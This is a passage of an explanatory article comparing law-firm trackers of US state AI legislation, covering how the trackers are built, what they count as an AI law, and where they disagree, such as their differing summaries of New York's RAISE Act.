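# Law-firm trackers of US state AI legislation

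## Why do law firms publish free trackers of state AI laws?

A legislative tracker is a public web page or table, updated from time to time, that lists bills or laws on one subject. Several large law firms publish free trackers of US state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, the US page of White & Case's *AI Watch*, and the *US state-by-state AI legislation snapshot* from Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP). On 5 December 2026, *AI Watch* also covered more than thirty other countries and international bodies.

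All three firms advise businesses that build or use AI systems. Those businesses need to know which state laws apply to them, but the laws come from fifty legislatures and change from month to month. A firm that publishes a tracker shows potential clients what it could do for them.

### From bill to law in force

A state law normally starts as a bill that a legislator introduces. On average, fewer than 15 per cent of bills become law, according to the March 2026 copy of *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker kept by the government-relations firm MultiState. Even at this first stage, a list is hard to keep. New York and several other states use companion bills, so a single law often has two bills. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts New York's pairs once among the laws enacted and twice among the bills introduced. Of the 44 states that began the second year of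 a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from 2025. In the other 21, those bills died and their sponsors had to reintroduce them.

Next, the legislature passes the bill, often after rewriting it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act began as a broad measure resembling the European Union's AI Act. By the time Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, lawmakers had removed most of the duties on private companies, so a summary of the first draft would have misled readers that summer.

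A governor can still veto a bill after the legislature passes it. In 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment resulting from automated decisions. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI models, was still awaiting the governor's decision in late November 2025, after the legislature had finished for the year. It became law on 19 December.

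In New York, a bill's text may change even after it is signed, because the governor and the legislature often agree on a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that changes the bill. In January 2026, Orrick's entry for the RAISE Act showed the text as it would read after amendments that were "widely expected to be passed", according to *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026), the firm's own bulletin republished on JD Supra. For a time, the entry therefore described a text that was not yet law. The 16 June edition of Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) linked to four New York bill numbers for this one act.

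The effective date, the day from which an enacted law applies, can fall long after the signature, and legislators can move it, so a date recorded once may become outdated. Colorado's AI Act, for example, was the country's first comprehensive AI law. It was enacted on 17 May 2024 and was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the Act before any of its duties applied. The new law drops the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

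Finally, a court can issue an injunction that bars the state from enforcing all or part of a law. The statute and its effective date don't change, so the legislature's website may not mention the order. Lawsuits can also delay enforcement or leave a law's future uncertain without an injunction. In Colorado, a federal judge approved a joint request from the plaintiff and the state's attorney general to delay enforcement. In California, another federal court refused to block a law on disclosing AI training data, but the case is continuing, so companies must comply with a law that could still be struck down.

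### Why companies watch the states

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. On 5 December 2026, White & Case listed only one federal statute specific to AI, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. Congress also has not stopped states from passing their own AI laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

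President Trump then turned to an executive order. Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The legal aim is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but critics doubt that a president can achieve this alone. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

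States kept legislating, but with narrower bills. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes measures on chatbots that talk to children and on employers' use of AI, which replaced broader attempts that governors had vetoed or derailed.

Federal pressure continued through 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado had already repealed that act by then, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). In August the Justice Department backed a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*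 (2026).

A federal statute would matter more than any of this, and members of Congress are discussing one. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect rules for businesses that only use AI, or protections for minors. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten to move toward floor preemption. In September, 26 attorneys general also urged Congress to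 create a federal law (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

None of this has yet relieved companies of their general duty to follow state law. White & Case advises businesses to keep complying with applicable state laws and to watch both the state and federal governments.

### How much there is to track

The number of bills has grown fast by every count, although each counter uses its own definition of an AI bill. *Making Order Out of the Chaos* (Kudon, 2024), an Orrick slide deck dated 9 October 2024, lists 67 bills for 2022, 190 for 2023 and 725 for 2024, with four question marks for 2025. It compares these figures with those for consumer privacy, where states introduced 30, 70 and 300 bills in the first three years of activity.

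MultiState had counted 1,136 bills and 136 enactments for 2025 by November of that year, with seven states still in session, and by March 2026 it had raised the totals to 1,208 and 145. Only partial figures are available for 2026. A copy of MultiState's page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists 1,561 bills in 45 states by March. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives a mid-year count of enactments by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs.

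| Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Who counted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67 | – | Kudon, October 2024 |
| 2023 | 190 | – | Kudon, October 2024 |
| 2024 | 725 | – | Kudon, October 2024 |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | MultiState, March 2026 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | MultiState, March 2026 |
| 2025 | – | 159 | Brennen, July 2026 |
| 2026, to March | 1,561 | – | MultiState, as copied by Longterm Wiki |
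| 2026, to 1 July | – | 109 | Brennen, July 2026 |

MultiState counted nearly twice as many bills in 2025 as in 2024, and more in the first months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Enactments have not kept pace: Brennen's centre had counted 121 in 39 states by 1 July 2025, and 109 in 29 states a year later. He thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws, though he found no simple pattern by party or by the broadband money at stake. But on 1 December 2026 a trade association for technology companies reported that nearly every state with a session that year had introduced AI legislation (Jones, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, 2026).

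Most of these laws matter little to companies. MultiState had counted 136 enactments by November 2025 and found that only 26 place specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Nearly half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, typically by penalising the people who make or spread them. Others set up study groups or bound only public agencies. A business will therefore pay for help finding and reading the two dozen or so laws that might bind it.

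### What the firms gain

The firms say their trackers are meant to help clients. In the May 2026 copy of its tracker, BCLP wrote that it tracks AI bills "to help our clients stay informed in this rapidly-changing regulatory landscape". In *State AI Law Tracker*, Chung, Velasquez and Thayer write that the goal of Epstein Becker Green, a firm known for health care and employment law, is to help clients understand which laws exist and which duties may already apply to them.

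Firms could send all this to clients by email, but a public page also reaches people who are not yet clients, and the firms have designed their pages to attract them. White & Case and Orrick invite readers to subscribe to updates, which gives the firms the addresses of people interested in the subject. BCLP lists lawyers' telephone numbers. In the August 2026 copy, Orrick's tracker page also advertised a team of 350 lawyers who had advised more than 500 clients in the past twelve months, and the firm's place on a trade magazine's short list of "Standouts for AI Expertise".

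A law firm that advises on state AI laws has to monitor them anyway, so publishing a tracker probably takes only modest extra work. MultiState says it compiles its public count from the tracking it does for hundreds of clients.

Professional rules also affect what the pages say. BCLP warns that its material "may be 'Attorney Advertising'" under the ethics rules of some jurisdictions, and names a responsible lawyer for that purpose. It adds that the material "is not comprehensive" and "is not legal advice", and that reading it does not make anyone a client. White & Case likewise calls its state-by-state overview "not an exhaustive list". These disclaimers protect the firm if a reader relies on the page and is harmed. They also mark where the free service ends, since a reader who wants to know how a law applies to a particular product has to hire a lawyer.

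### Whose side are the firms on?

Law firms have clients with a stake in these laws, and Orrick is the clearest case. It acts for companies that build AI models, applications and infrastructure, defends AI companies in court and advises on the financing of AI ventures. It also helps companies influence legislation. Kudon's slides rank the states in three tiers for "legislative engagement", based on how likely each is to act and how much of a precedent it might set. They also list email addresses for legislative leaders and the members behind the most comprehensive AI bills, along with trade associations that can "amplify your voice".

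The firm that summarises the laws also advises companies that oppose some of them. It might exaggerate for two reasons. Making state law look more burdensome or chaotic than it is would suit clients who want Congress to preempt it. Padding the list could also bring in business, because an anxious reader is more likely to call a lawyer. The firm would have little reason to play down a duty, since a client who trusted the summary could end up breaking the law.

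The format limits how far a firm could slant its tracker. In the July 2026 copy, each row of Orrick's table gives a law's name, a link to it, its effective date, its key requirements and its penalties. In the row for Alabama's Child Protection Act of 2024, Orrick writes that the act extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to computer-generated images that are "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones, and that existing criminal penalties apply. That wording does not favour developers, and readers can follow the link to check it against the law.

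White & Case writes at greater length, which leaves more room for emphasis. Its Colorado entry includes xAI's constitutional objections to the original act and the Justice Department's support for them, but none of Colorado's arguments in reply, which makes it mildly unbalanced. On the same page, however, the firm reports the California court's refusal to block the training-data law and advises businesses to obey state law, neither of which favors the industry. There is no other sign of slant in the firms' wording. Bias in what a tracker leaves out would be harder to see, and finding it would require comparing the lists with the statute books.

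### Trackers from outside the law firms

Several other organisations keep similar lists for different audiences. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, publishes its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) for people who handle compliance inside companies. The tracker covers only laws that apply across industries and bind private organisations. When last updated, on 6 October 2025, it listed seven laws in four states and still gave Colorado's abandoned effective date of 1 February 2026. The National Conference of State Legislatures keeps its list for legislators and their staff. Its count of bills aimed at the private sector rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to the IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

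MultiState is a business like the law firms, but it sells legislative tracking and government relations services. It defines AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars and facial recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum is a non-profit that concentrates on bills likely to affect companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports 210 such bills in 42 states for 2025. The Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists only 27 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 the Forum added a separate tracker for chatbot bills, which it updates on Thursdays.

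## Who compiles the trackers, and what does each record?

Of the three best-known law-firm trackers, Orrick's is a table of enacted laws, White & Case's is a long essay on the whole country, and BCLP's is a list of bills that passed, failed or are still pending. The firms name "contacts" or "contributors", who may or may not write the entries, but no editor.

All three trackers appear to come from practices that advise on data privacy, probably because many early state rules on AI were part of privacy laws, which privacy lawyers would have been following anyway. When BCLP published its first list in March 2023, few states had laws specifically about AI. Much of the list consisted of consumer privacy laws with clauses on profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate people or predict things about them. BCLP's *U.S. State Legislative Bills on AI* (2023), updated that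 June, counts four AI bills as enacted in 2023, all of them general privacy laws and one still awaiting signature.

### Orrick: a table of enacted laws

Orrick offers its tracker as a map and a table. In the copy of 26 October 2026, the table had seven columns. Two of them, the state and the "AI scope" (a subject label such as "AI Healthcare"), help readers find a law, and the other five describe it. The penalties listed range from $500 per violation, for automated calls that fail to disclose an artificial voice, to a felony charge in Alabama for repeatedly distributing election deepfakes. Readers can download the table as a PDF. Since early 2026 they have also been able to search it and filter it by state, date or scope, according to the firm's January bulletin on JD Supra.

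Orrick's table leaves out pending bills and states with no AI law. Many of the listed laws do not apply yet, although Orrick introduces the page with the question "Which states have AI laws in effect today?" The October copy includes a California law on AI auditors that takes effect on 1 January 2029. It also includes California's regulations on automated decision-making, which came from a state agency rather than the legislature.

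Some laws take effect in stages, but Orrick's effective-date column doesn't list every date. For California's AI Transparency Act, the column gives 2 August 2026, when providers of generative AI must start marking the images, audio and video their systems produce. Duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, and duties for makers of cameras and phones begin on 1 January 2028. Orrick gives those two later dates only in the text on key requirements, so a phone maker that filters the table by effective date could overlook its deadline.

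Orrick covers pending bills in its monthly email rather than in its table. The January 2026 edition had one section on new state laws and another on bills the firm was watching. The second section included SB 867, a California bill to ban toys containing companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Orrick added SB 867 to the table only after it became law, and by 26 October the table listed it as a temporary ban from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031.

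Orrick's tracker was online by September 2024, as part of an AI "resource center" that also covered the European Union's AI Act. The firm has promised monthly updates on the page since at least then. The October 2026 table suggests that it roughly keeps to this schedule, because the table includes a California law on election deepfakes that had taken effect on 19 September, at most 37 days earlier.

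Orrick names no lawyers in the June 2026 copy of its map. In February 2026, its AI practice page, *Global Counsel to AI Companies*, listed Shannon Yavorsky, Laura Barr, Annette Hurst and Nick Farnsworth as key contacts. The order of the subject labels on the page suggests that Farnsworth is the contact for the tracker, Barr for corporate work and Hurst for litigation. There is no sign that Barr or Hurst works on the tracker.

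Farnsworth is a partner who specialises in data. Orrick's *Nicholas Farnsworth on AI State Regulatory Activity* (2025) describes a conference session he led with representatives of state attorneys general on how regulators apply existing consumer protection laws to AI. Yavorsky co-leads the firm's AI practice and its global Cyber, Privacy & Data Innovation group, according to the May 2026 copy of Orrick's *Shannon Yavorsky*. The firm sends readers with questions about state AI laws to the privacy group, so the tracker most likely belongs to that group.

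### White & Case: one essay for the whole country

White & Case's *AI Watch* is a worldwide project, and the American states are a small part of it. On 18 November 2026, it had 34 entries, covering 28 countries and territories and six international bodies such as the OECD and the African Union. Each entry is an essay that follows a common template, with headings for the laws that regulate AI directly, other laws that affect it, the definition of AI, who and what the rules apply to, risk categories, regulators and penalties.

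This template works best for a country with a single national AI law. The United States has none, and in the copy of 5 December 2026, the text under six headings of the US entry begins by repeating this. White & Case covers state laws under the heading on the status of AI legislation, grouping them by subject into high-risk systems and automated decisions, transparency, chatbots, algorithmic pricing, and other notable laws. The firm lists the entry's reading time as 44 minutes, compared with 20 for the next longest entry, on Spain.

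Grouping by subject makes it harder to look up one state. For example, Texas's main AI law is in the part on high-risk systems, while a Texas statute that set up an AI advisory council appears much further down, under the definition of AI. But the essay form lets White & Case compare states, which is difficult in a table. The firm explains that California, New York and Connecticut all restrict pricing algorithms for rented homes, but that Connecticut bans only the use of competitors' non-public data, so landlords there may still use public data in the software.

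The state part of White & Case's essay covers enacted laws, some regulations, and a New York City ordinance on hiring tools. The essay does describe pending bills in Congress, such as the GUARD Act, which would bar people under 18 from using AI companions.

White & Case says it updates *AI Watch* "on a regular basis" but puts no revision date on the US essay. The latest federal policy event in the essay is an executive order of 2 June 2026. The section on chatbots omits California's toy ban, which Orrick had listed by late October. The firm probably last revised the essay thoroughly in June, about six months before the December copy.

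The firm gives no start date either, but the project is probably more than two years old. In November 2026 the front page still described the Council of Europe's AI convention as under development. According to the US essay, the United States signed that convention on 5 September 2024, so the description must have been written before then.

The contacts for *AI Watch* as a whole are the partners Tim Hickman in London, Hope Anderson in Los Angeles, Erin Hanson in New York and Sylvia Lorenz in Berlin. On the US page, White & Case also credits the staff attorney Burak Haylamaz and the associate Juliann Susas, both in Los Angeles, as contributors. According to *AI Regulatory*, the page of the White & Case team that advises on AI rules, the team is part of the firm's Data, Privacy & Cybersecurity practice. The tracker is the first publication featured on that page.

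### BCLP: bills at every stage

BCLP has the earliest confirmed start of the three. Its *2023 State-by-State Artificial Intelligence Legislation Snapshot* (2023) describes a map "current as of March 22, 2023", which the firm planned to update every quarter. BCLP first said it tracked proposed and enacted bills. It had added failed bills by the edition of 12 February 2024, which the legal research blog beSpacific quoted.

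The schedule has become vaguer since then. A website that reposted the introduction on 30 September 2024 still used the 7 June edition, in which BCLP again promised quarterly updates. By May 2025 the firm had removed the date and promised only to update the map "regularly". Readers can no longer tell from the current page when BCLP last revised it.

Readers of BCLP's tracker click on a state to see its bills. A full printout from May 2025 ran to 96 pages, with each state's bills under the headings "enacted", "proposed" and "failed". It listed five bills for Alaska, one proposed and four failed. Orrick's table of October 2026 does not include Alaska. A typical BCLP entry includes the date of introduction and a one-paragraph summary, often with the bill's own definitions. Many entries also include the date the law takes effect and whether individuals can sue under it.

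BCLP's tracker keeps failed bills, so readers can follow a proposal from one session to the next. California legislators introduced AB 331 in 2023 to make companies assess the impact of software that helps make decisions such as whom to hire or house. It failed, and in 2024 they introduced AB 2930, which was nearly identical but no longer let individuals sue. In 2025 a third version added a right to appeal the software's decisions. Orrick's table would include any of these bills only if it became law.

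By May 2026 BCLP had added a table, which it presented as a way to follow AI regulation in more depth and still called "new" on 10 September 2026. The page is listed under the firm's Data Privacy & Security practice, and its contacts are Golareh Mahdavi and Amy de La Lama. The 2025 copy places Mahdavi in San Francisco and de La Lama in Boulder, and also names a third contact, Christian Auty in Chicago, who does not appear in the 2026 copies.

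### One law in three trackers

All three trackers include California's AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish information about the data they used to train their systems.

Orrick's row of October 2026 is the quickest to use. It lists what a developer must publish, including the data's sources, the number of data points, whether any of the data is copyrighted, and when the developer collected it. It also gives the effective date, 1 January 2026, and records that the law specifies no penalty.

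BCLP's May 2025 entry gives less detail on what must be published and more on who must publish it. The law also applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a generative AI system, which includes fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. It covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022. A company that had fine-tuned another firm's model would learn from BCLP that the law might apply to it, but could easily conclude from Orrick's row that it did not.

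White & Case quotes the legal definition of generative AI and reports on the lawsuit against the act. Neither Orrick's row nor BCLP's entry mentions a lawsuit. A reader can start with Orrick to find the law, then check BCLP for who is covered and White & Case for what the courts have done.

### Other law firms

Many other firms keep trackers, and some have let them go out of date. Clifford Chance's *United States AI State Laws Tracker* (2025) has a map of bills and laws that readers can search by keyword or filter by state, status and category. Its contacts are the partners Devika Kornbacher, James McPhillips and Violetta Kokolus. The firm says it updates the tracker regularly, but in July 2026 the page still listed its last update as 2 October 2025, before New York enacted the RAISE Act and Colorado replaced its AI Act.

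Steptoe publishes its tracker as a series of dated PDFs. Steptoe's *State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) covered the session under way that September. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), issued separately in January 2026, lists the laws enacted in 2025. Editions for the 2026 session are dated 16 March, 1 May, 16 June and 3 August. The June edition gives the status of every bill it lists, including failed and vetoed ones, but covers only selected topics in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia.

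Epstein Becker Green's map seems to be the newest, since its title includes the year 2026. Chung and colleagues developed it and include only enacted laws, in three categories: health care, employment, and cross-industry. The firm explains its method in more detail than the others. In its launch announcement, it says that its lawyers and research staff compile the data from primary sources and that each summary is independently reviewed. Adam Forman, who co-leads the firm's AI working group, said the map differs from competitors' because the firm does not rely on "third-party vendors or aggregators", but he did not say which competitors do.

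Epstein Becker Green has clearly kept its map going, since the file behind it, *Enacted State AI Bills in the United States* (2026), has 10 July 2026 in its name. In *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), the firm promises continuous updates as governors sign new bills.

Taft's bulletin, "Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws", is simpler. It was online in August 2026 and gives a bill number and a summary of about one sentence for most laws. Fisher Phillips' *AI Legislation Map* is for employers and also comes as a table. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Legislation Tracker* is a clickable map that includes bills on automated decision-making and data protection.

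One well-known tracker seems to have moved with its author to another firm. David Stauss wrote *Byte Back AI*, a weekly Husch Blackwell newsletter. Most issues were for paying subscribers and included an updated chart of state AI bills. Stauss's author page at *Byte Back AI* lists nothing after 21 July 2025 and still describes him as a Husch Blackwell partner. On 31 July 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) announced that he had joined its Privacy and Cyber group. He was still a partner there in May 2026, according to the firm's list of press coverage.

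His new firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, publishes a similar bulletin for free. The 6 April issue of its *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) was the twelfth that year, so the bulletin came out nearly weekly while most legislatures were sitting. Each issue reports by topic how bills moved that week, from introduction through committee votes to signature. The copy on JD Supra names no author, but it repeats word for word a sentence from Stauss's old newsletter warning that the contents are "time-sensitive and subject to change", so he or his colleagues probably brought the format with them.

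The table below compares the main trackers. Its last column shows the latest evidence that each one has been updated, because several firms promise only "regular" updates.

| Firm | Format | Stages covered | Update schedule | Latest evidence of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrick | Map and table | Enacted | Monthly | After mid-September 2026 |
| White & Case | Essay | Enacted state laws; federal laws and bills | "Regular" | June 2026 |
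| BCLP | Map and table | Proposed, failed and enacted | "Regular" | No date given |
| Clifford Chance | Searchable map | Bills and enacted laws | "Regular" | 2 October 2025 |
| Steptoe | PDF | Selected bills at every stage, five states | Every six to seven weeks in 2026 | 3 August 2026 |
| Epstein Becker Green | Map | Enacted | As governors sign bills | 10 July 2026 |
| Taft | List | Enacted | Not known | Online in August 2026 |
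| Troutman Pepper Locke | Bulletin | Pending and newly enacted | Nearly weekly in session | 6 April 2026 |

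## How do the trackers classify AI laws, and why do they disagree?

In January 2026, Orrick said its tracker covered "160+" laws. Two months later, IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed eight. The counts differ because each publisher has its own inclusion rule, meaning its test for which laws belong on the list, and there is no standard one.

### What counts as an AI law

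IAPP has the narrowest rule. It includes only laws that apply across industries and bind private organisations. This excludes New York City's law on hiring tools and an Illinois law on AI in employment, although IAPP says such laws matter to many businesses. As of 3 March 2026, eight signed laws in five states met the rule.

BCLP includes legislation that would "directly impact" how a business develops or deploys AI. In a footnote to the 2026 copies of its tracker, the firm adds laws on automated decision-making, while noting that not all such systems use AI. It omits laws on biometric data and facial recognition, along with "sector-specific administrative laws", a phrase it does not define. This probably excludes Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which White & Case discusses because plaintiffs are using it against a company that trained music-generating AI on audio clips.

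Orrick has broadened its tracker to include consumer privacy laws. In September 2024, it described the tracker's contents as "AI-specific laws" and said it excluded biometric and comprehensive privacy laws. The copy of 26 October 2026 has neither statement and lists 21 state consumer privacy acts, which qualify because they let people opt out of profiling used in decisions about loans, housing or jobs. One of them, the Colorado Privacy Act, has applied since July 2023, so it was already in force when Orrick said it excluded such laws. Anyone who compares the 2024 and 2026 lists could mistake this editorial change for new legislation.

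Orrick's table also includes laws much older than today's AI systems. A 2006 Missouri law covers computer-generated child pornography, and a 2018 Connecticut law regulates surge pricing by ride-hailing companies. Orrick seems to include laws that could apply to AI, even if legislators did not have AI in mind. Hunton, another law firm, searches by keyword from 2018 onward and reviews the results by hand. That method could miss a law that never mentions AI.

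Steptoe's October 2025 edition included only bills from the current session but covered a broad range of subjects. Its list of enacted laws included a California measure on data centres and electricity companies, and an Illinois study of AI-powered road safety cameras.

Epstein Becker Green's three categories also determine which laws the firm lists. For example, a law against election deepfakes has no obvious place on the map that Chung and colleagues developed.

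### One law, several labels

The trackers also categorize AI laws differently. Orrick used 26 scope labels in October 2026, White & Case used five groups, and Steptoe used three "focus areas" (consumers, developers and the workplace). IAPP classifies each law by the type of AI it covers, which of twelve kinds of duty it imposes, such as assessments or staff training, and whether each duty falls on developers, deployers or distributors. The table shows how three well-known laws are classified.

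| Law | Orrick, October 2026 | White & Case, December 2026 | Steptoe, October 2025 | IAPP, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | User-Facing AI | Chatbots | Developers | Not listed |
| California SB 53, frontier models | Frontier or General-Purpose AI | Transparency | Developers | Foundation and frontier models |
| Texas HB 149, AI governance | Comprehensive AI | High-risk systems and automated decisions | Consumer-Facing | All AI systems |

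A chatbot law protects consumers by regulating developers, so none of these choices is wrong. But a company that checks only one of Steptoe's sections could miss a law that applies to it.

Orrick's labels are more precise, but the firm does not always apply them consistently. Laws on how health insurers use AI to review treatment or claims appear under "AI Healthcare" for California, Texas and Washington, and under "AI in Insurance" for Georgia, Iowa and Utah. Louisiana's disclosure rule for AI-altered election material is under "AI in Government", although most similar laws are under "AI in Political Advertising". In both cases, readers who filter the table by label will miss relevant laws.

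### How many laws does Orrick list?

Orrick's October 2026 table has 278 rows, covering every state except Alaska and Ohio. Orrick often splits a law that covers several subjects into multiple rows. Connecticut's SB 5 fills eight rows, on matters from layoffs to chatbots, and Utah's HB 276 fills four. Counting rows with the same bill number, code section or act name as one leaves about 249 laws. Four of those are agency regulations or city law, so roughly 245 are state statutes.

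| Orrick's scope label | Rows | Distinct laws |
|---|---|---|
| AI CSAM (child sexual abuse material) | 34 | 34 |
| AI Intimate Images | 33 | 33 |
| User-Facing AI | 26 | 26 |
| AI in Political Advertising | 25 | 25 |
| Automated Decision-Making | 24 | 24 |
| AI in Government | 23 | 23 |
| AI Healthcare | 21 | 20 |
| AI Transparency | 11 | 10 |
| AI Likeness | 11 | 11 |
| AI in Education | 9 | 9 |
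| AI in Employment | 8 | 6 |
| Algorithmic Pricing | 8 | 8 |
| Fourteen other labels | 45 | 45 |
| Whole table, each law counted once | 278 | about 249 |

Almost a quarter of the rows concern sexual images. Only the Texas act is labeled "Comprehensive AI". In 40 rows, the effective date is later than the date the copy was made.

Counting rows can also distort comparisons between states. Connecticut has 13 rows, the fifth-highest total, behind California, Utah, New York and Texas. But those rows cover only five laws, and ranked by number of laws, the state ties for fourteenth.

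Orrick's own figures were "150+" in July 2025 and "160+" in January 2026, so the list has grown by about half since January. Much of that growth is real. Orrick's list of 13 January has 22 California entries alphabetically up to the Digital Identity Theft Act. By October the same part of the list had 31, with no deletions. One of the additions, AB 502, amends an earlier law on election deepfakes, AB 2839. Orrick keeps both rows, so the old limit of 120 days before an election appears alongside the new one of 30.

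Even at this length, Orrick's table is far from complete. MultiState counted 244 enactments in 2024 and 2025 alone, while Orrick's 249 laws go back two decades. Orrick says it covers "key" laws, so it might skip a study group, but some of the missing laws bind businesses directly. White & Case's much shorter list includes two that Orrick lacks, Connecticut's HB 8002 on rent-setting software and Washington's SB 5886 on AI-generated likenesses. Orrick also omits Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which xAI is challenging in court.

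White & Case's tracker has larger gaps. Its December copy lists five states with laws on companion chatbots, while Orrick lists at least twelve. Some of the difference comes from laws passed since White & Case's last thorough revision, which was probably in June 2026. But White & Case also omits New York's companion chatbot law, which took effect in November 2025.

### The RAISE Act in two versions

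The trackers also disagree about what a law requires, which is more serious. Orrick and White & Case both list New York's RAISE Act with an effective date of 1 January 2027, but otherwise describe it very differently.

| | White & Case, 5 December 2026 | Orrick, 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $5 million in computing costs on one frontier model and over $100 million on such models in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
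| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| State agency | Division of homeland security and emergency services | Department of financial services |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban listed |
| Outside audit | Required | Not listed |

The difference matters most to a start-up that has spent $200 million training frontier models but earns little. It would be covered under White & Case's summary but not under Orrick's.

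The trackers probably disagree because a chapter amendment changed the act after it was signed. Orrick says its row reflects the amending bill, S 8828. IAPP warned in its March edition that the act was "to be amended" in line with that bill. White & Case mentions no amendment and appears to summarise an earlier text.

Later reports support Orrick. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), describes the same $500 million revenue threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls an Illinois act the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. That would be wrong if New York's act, signed seven months earlier, already required such audits.

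Delay alone doesn't explain White & Case's mistake, since IAPP had flagged the amendment three months before the essay's last thorough revision. Orrick and IAPP also cite different versions of the bill. Orrick says the legislature passed it as A 6453A, while IAPP links to A 6453B. New York uses the final letter to identify successive versions of a bill.

White & Case's omission of the Illinois act, SB 315, is a simpler case of delay. The governor signed the act in July 2026, and White & Case still did not list it on 5 December. A developer relying on White & Case would therefore prepare for an audit in New York, which does not require one, and overlook the audit in Illinois. Orrick includes SB 315 and its audit duty, but gives only the act's general effective date, 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the audits start in 2028.

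Orrick and White & Case both report that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, and both give the correct new effective date. Orrick describes the new duties in more detail, including the duty to tell people when software has contributed to a decision against them. White & Case explains which old duties are gone and mentions, unlike Orrick, that until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

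White & Case seems to add new passages to its tracker without always rewriting the old ones, which may explain its errors. In the Colorado entry, the firm describes the original act at length, mostly in the present tense, and says only near the end that the state has repealed it. Elsewhere it calls California's SB 1223 "recently enacted" and then explains what the bill would do "if signed into law".

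### Court orders and effective dates

California's AB 2655 requires large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. By January 2026, Orrick had marked it "broadly enjoined", meaning that a court has blocked most or all of it, and had given the case's name and docket number, *Kohls v. Bonta*. In December, White & Case still described the law as an ordinary duty without mentioning the case, so a platform could spend money complying with a law that the state cannot enforce. Orrick's note is much more useful, though it does not list which provisions, if any, survive.

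The firms also disagree on when some laws took effect. For example, an Arkansas law gives the person who prompts a generative AI tool ownership of its output, provided that the output does not infringe anyone's rights. Orrick says the law took effect on 21 April 2025, while White & Case's *From California to Kentucky* (2025) gives 3 August 2025.

An August date is more plausible because Arkansas laws normally take effect about three months after the legislature adjourns, unless they contain an emergency clause or set their own date. Orrick's April date may be the day the governor approved the act. The difference would matter in a dispute over who owned something made between April and August 2025.

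Orrick and White & Case list different effective dates for New York City's law on hiring tools because they use "effective" differently. Orrick gives 1 January 2023, when the law took effect, and White & Case gives 5 July 2023, when the city began to enforce it.

White & Case is more helpful than Orrick on California's automated decision-making regulations. It explains that the duty to assess risks began on 1 January 2026, while the duties to notify consumers and let them opt out begin a year later. Orrick lists all three duties under the later date, so a business could think it had another year to start its risk assessments.

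### Mistakes inside Orrick's table

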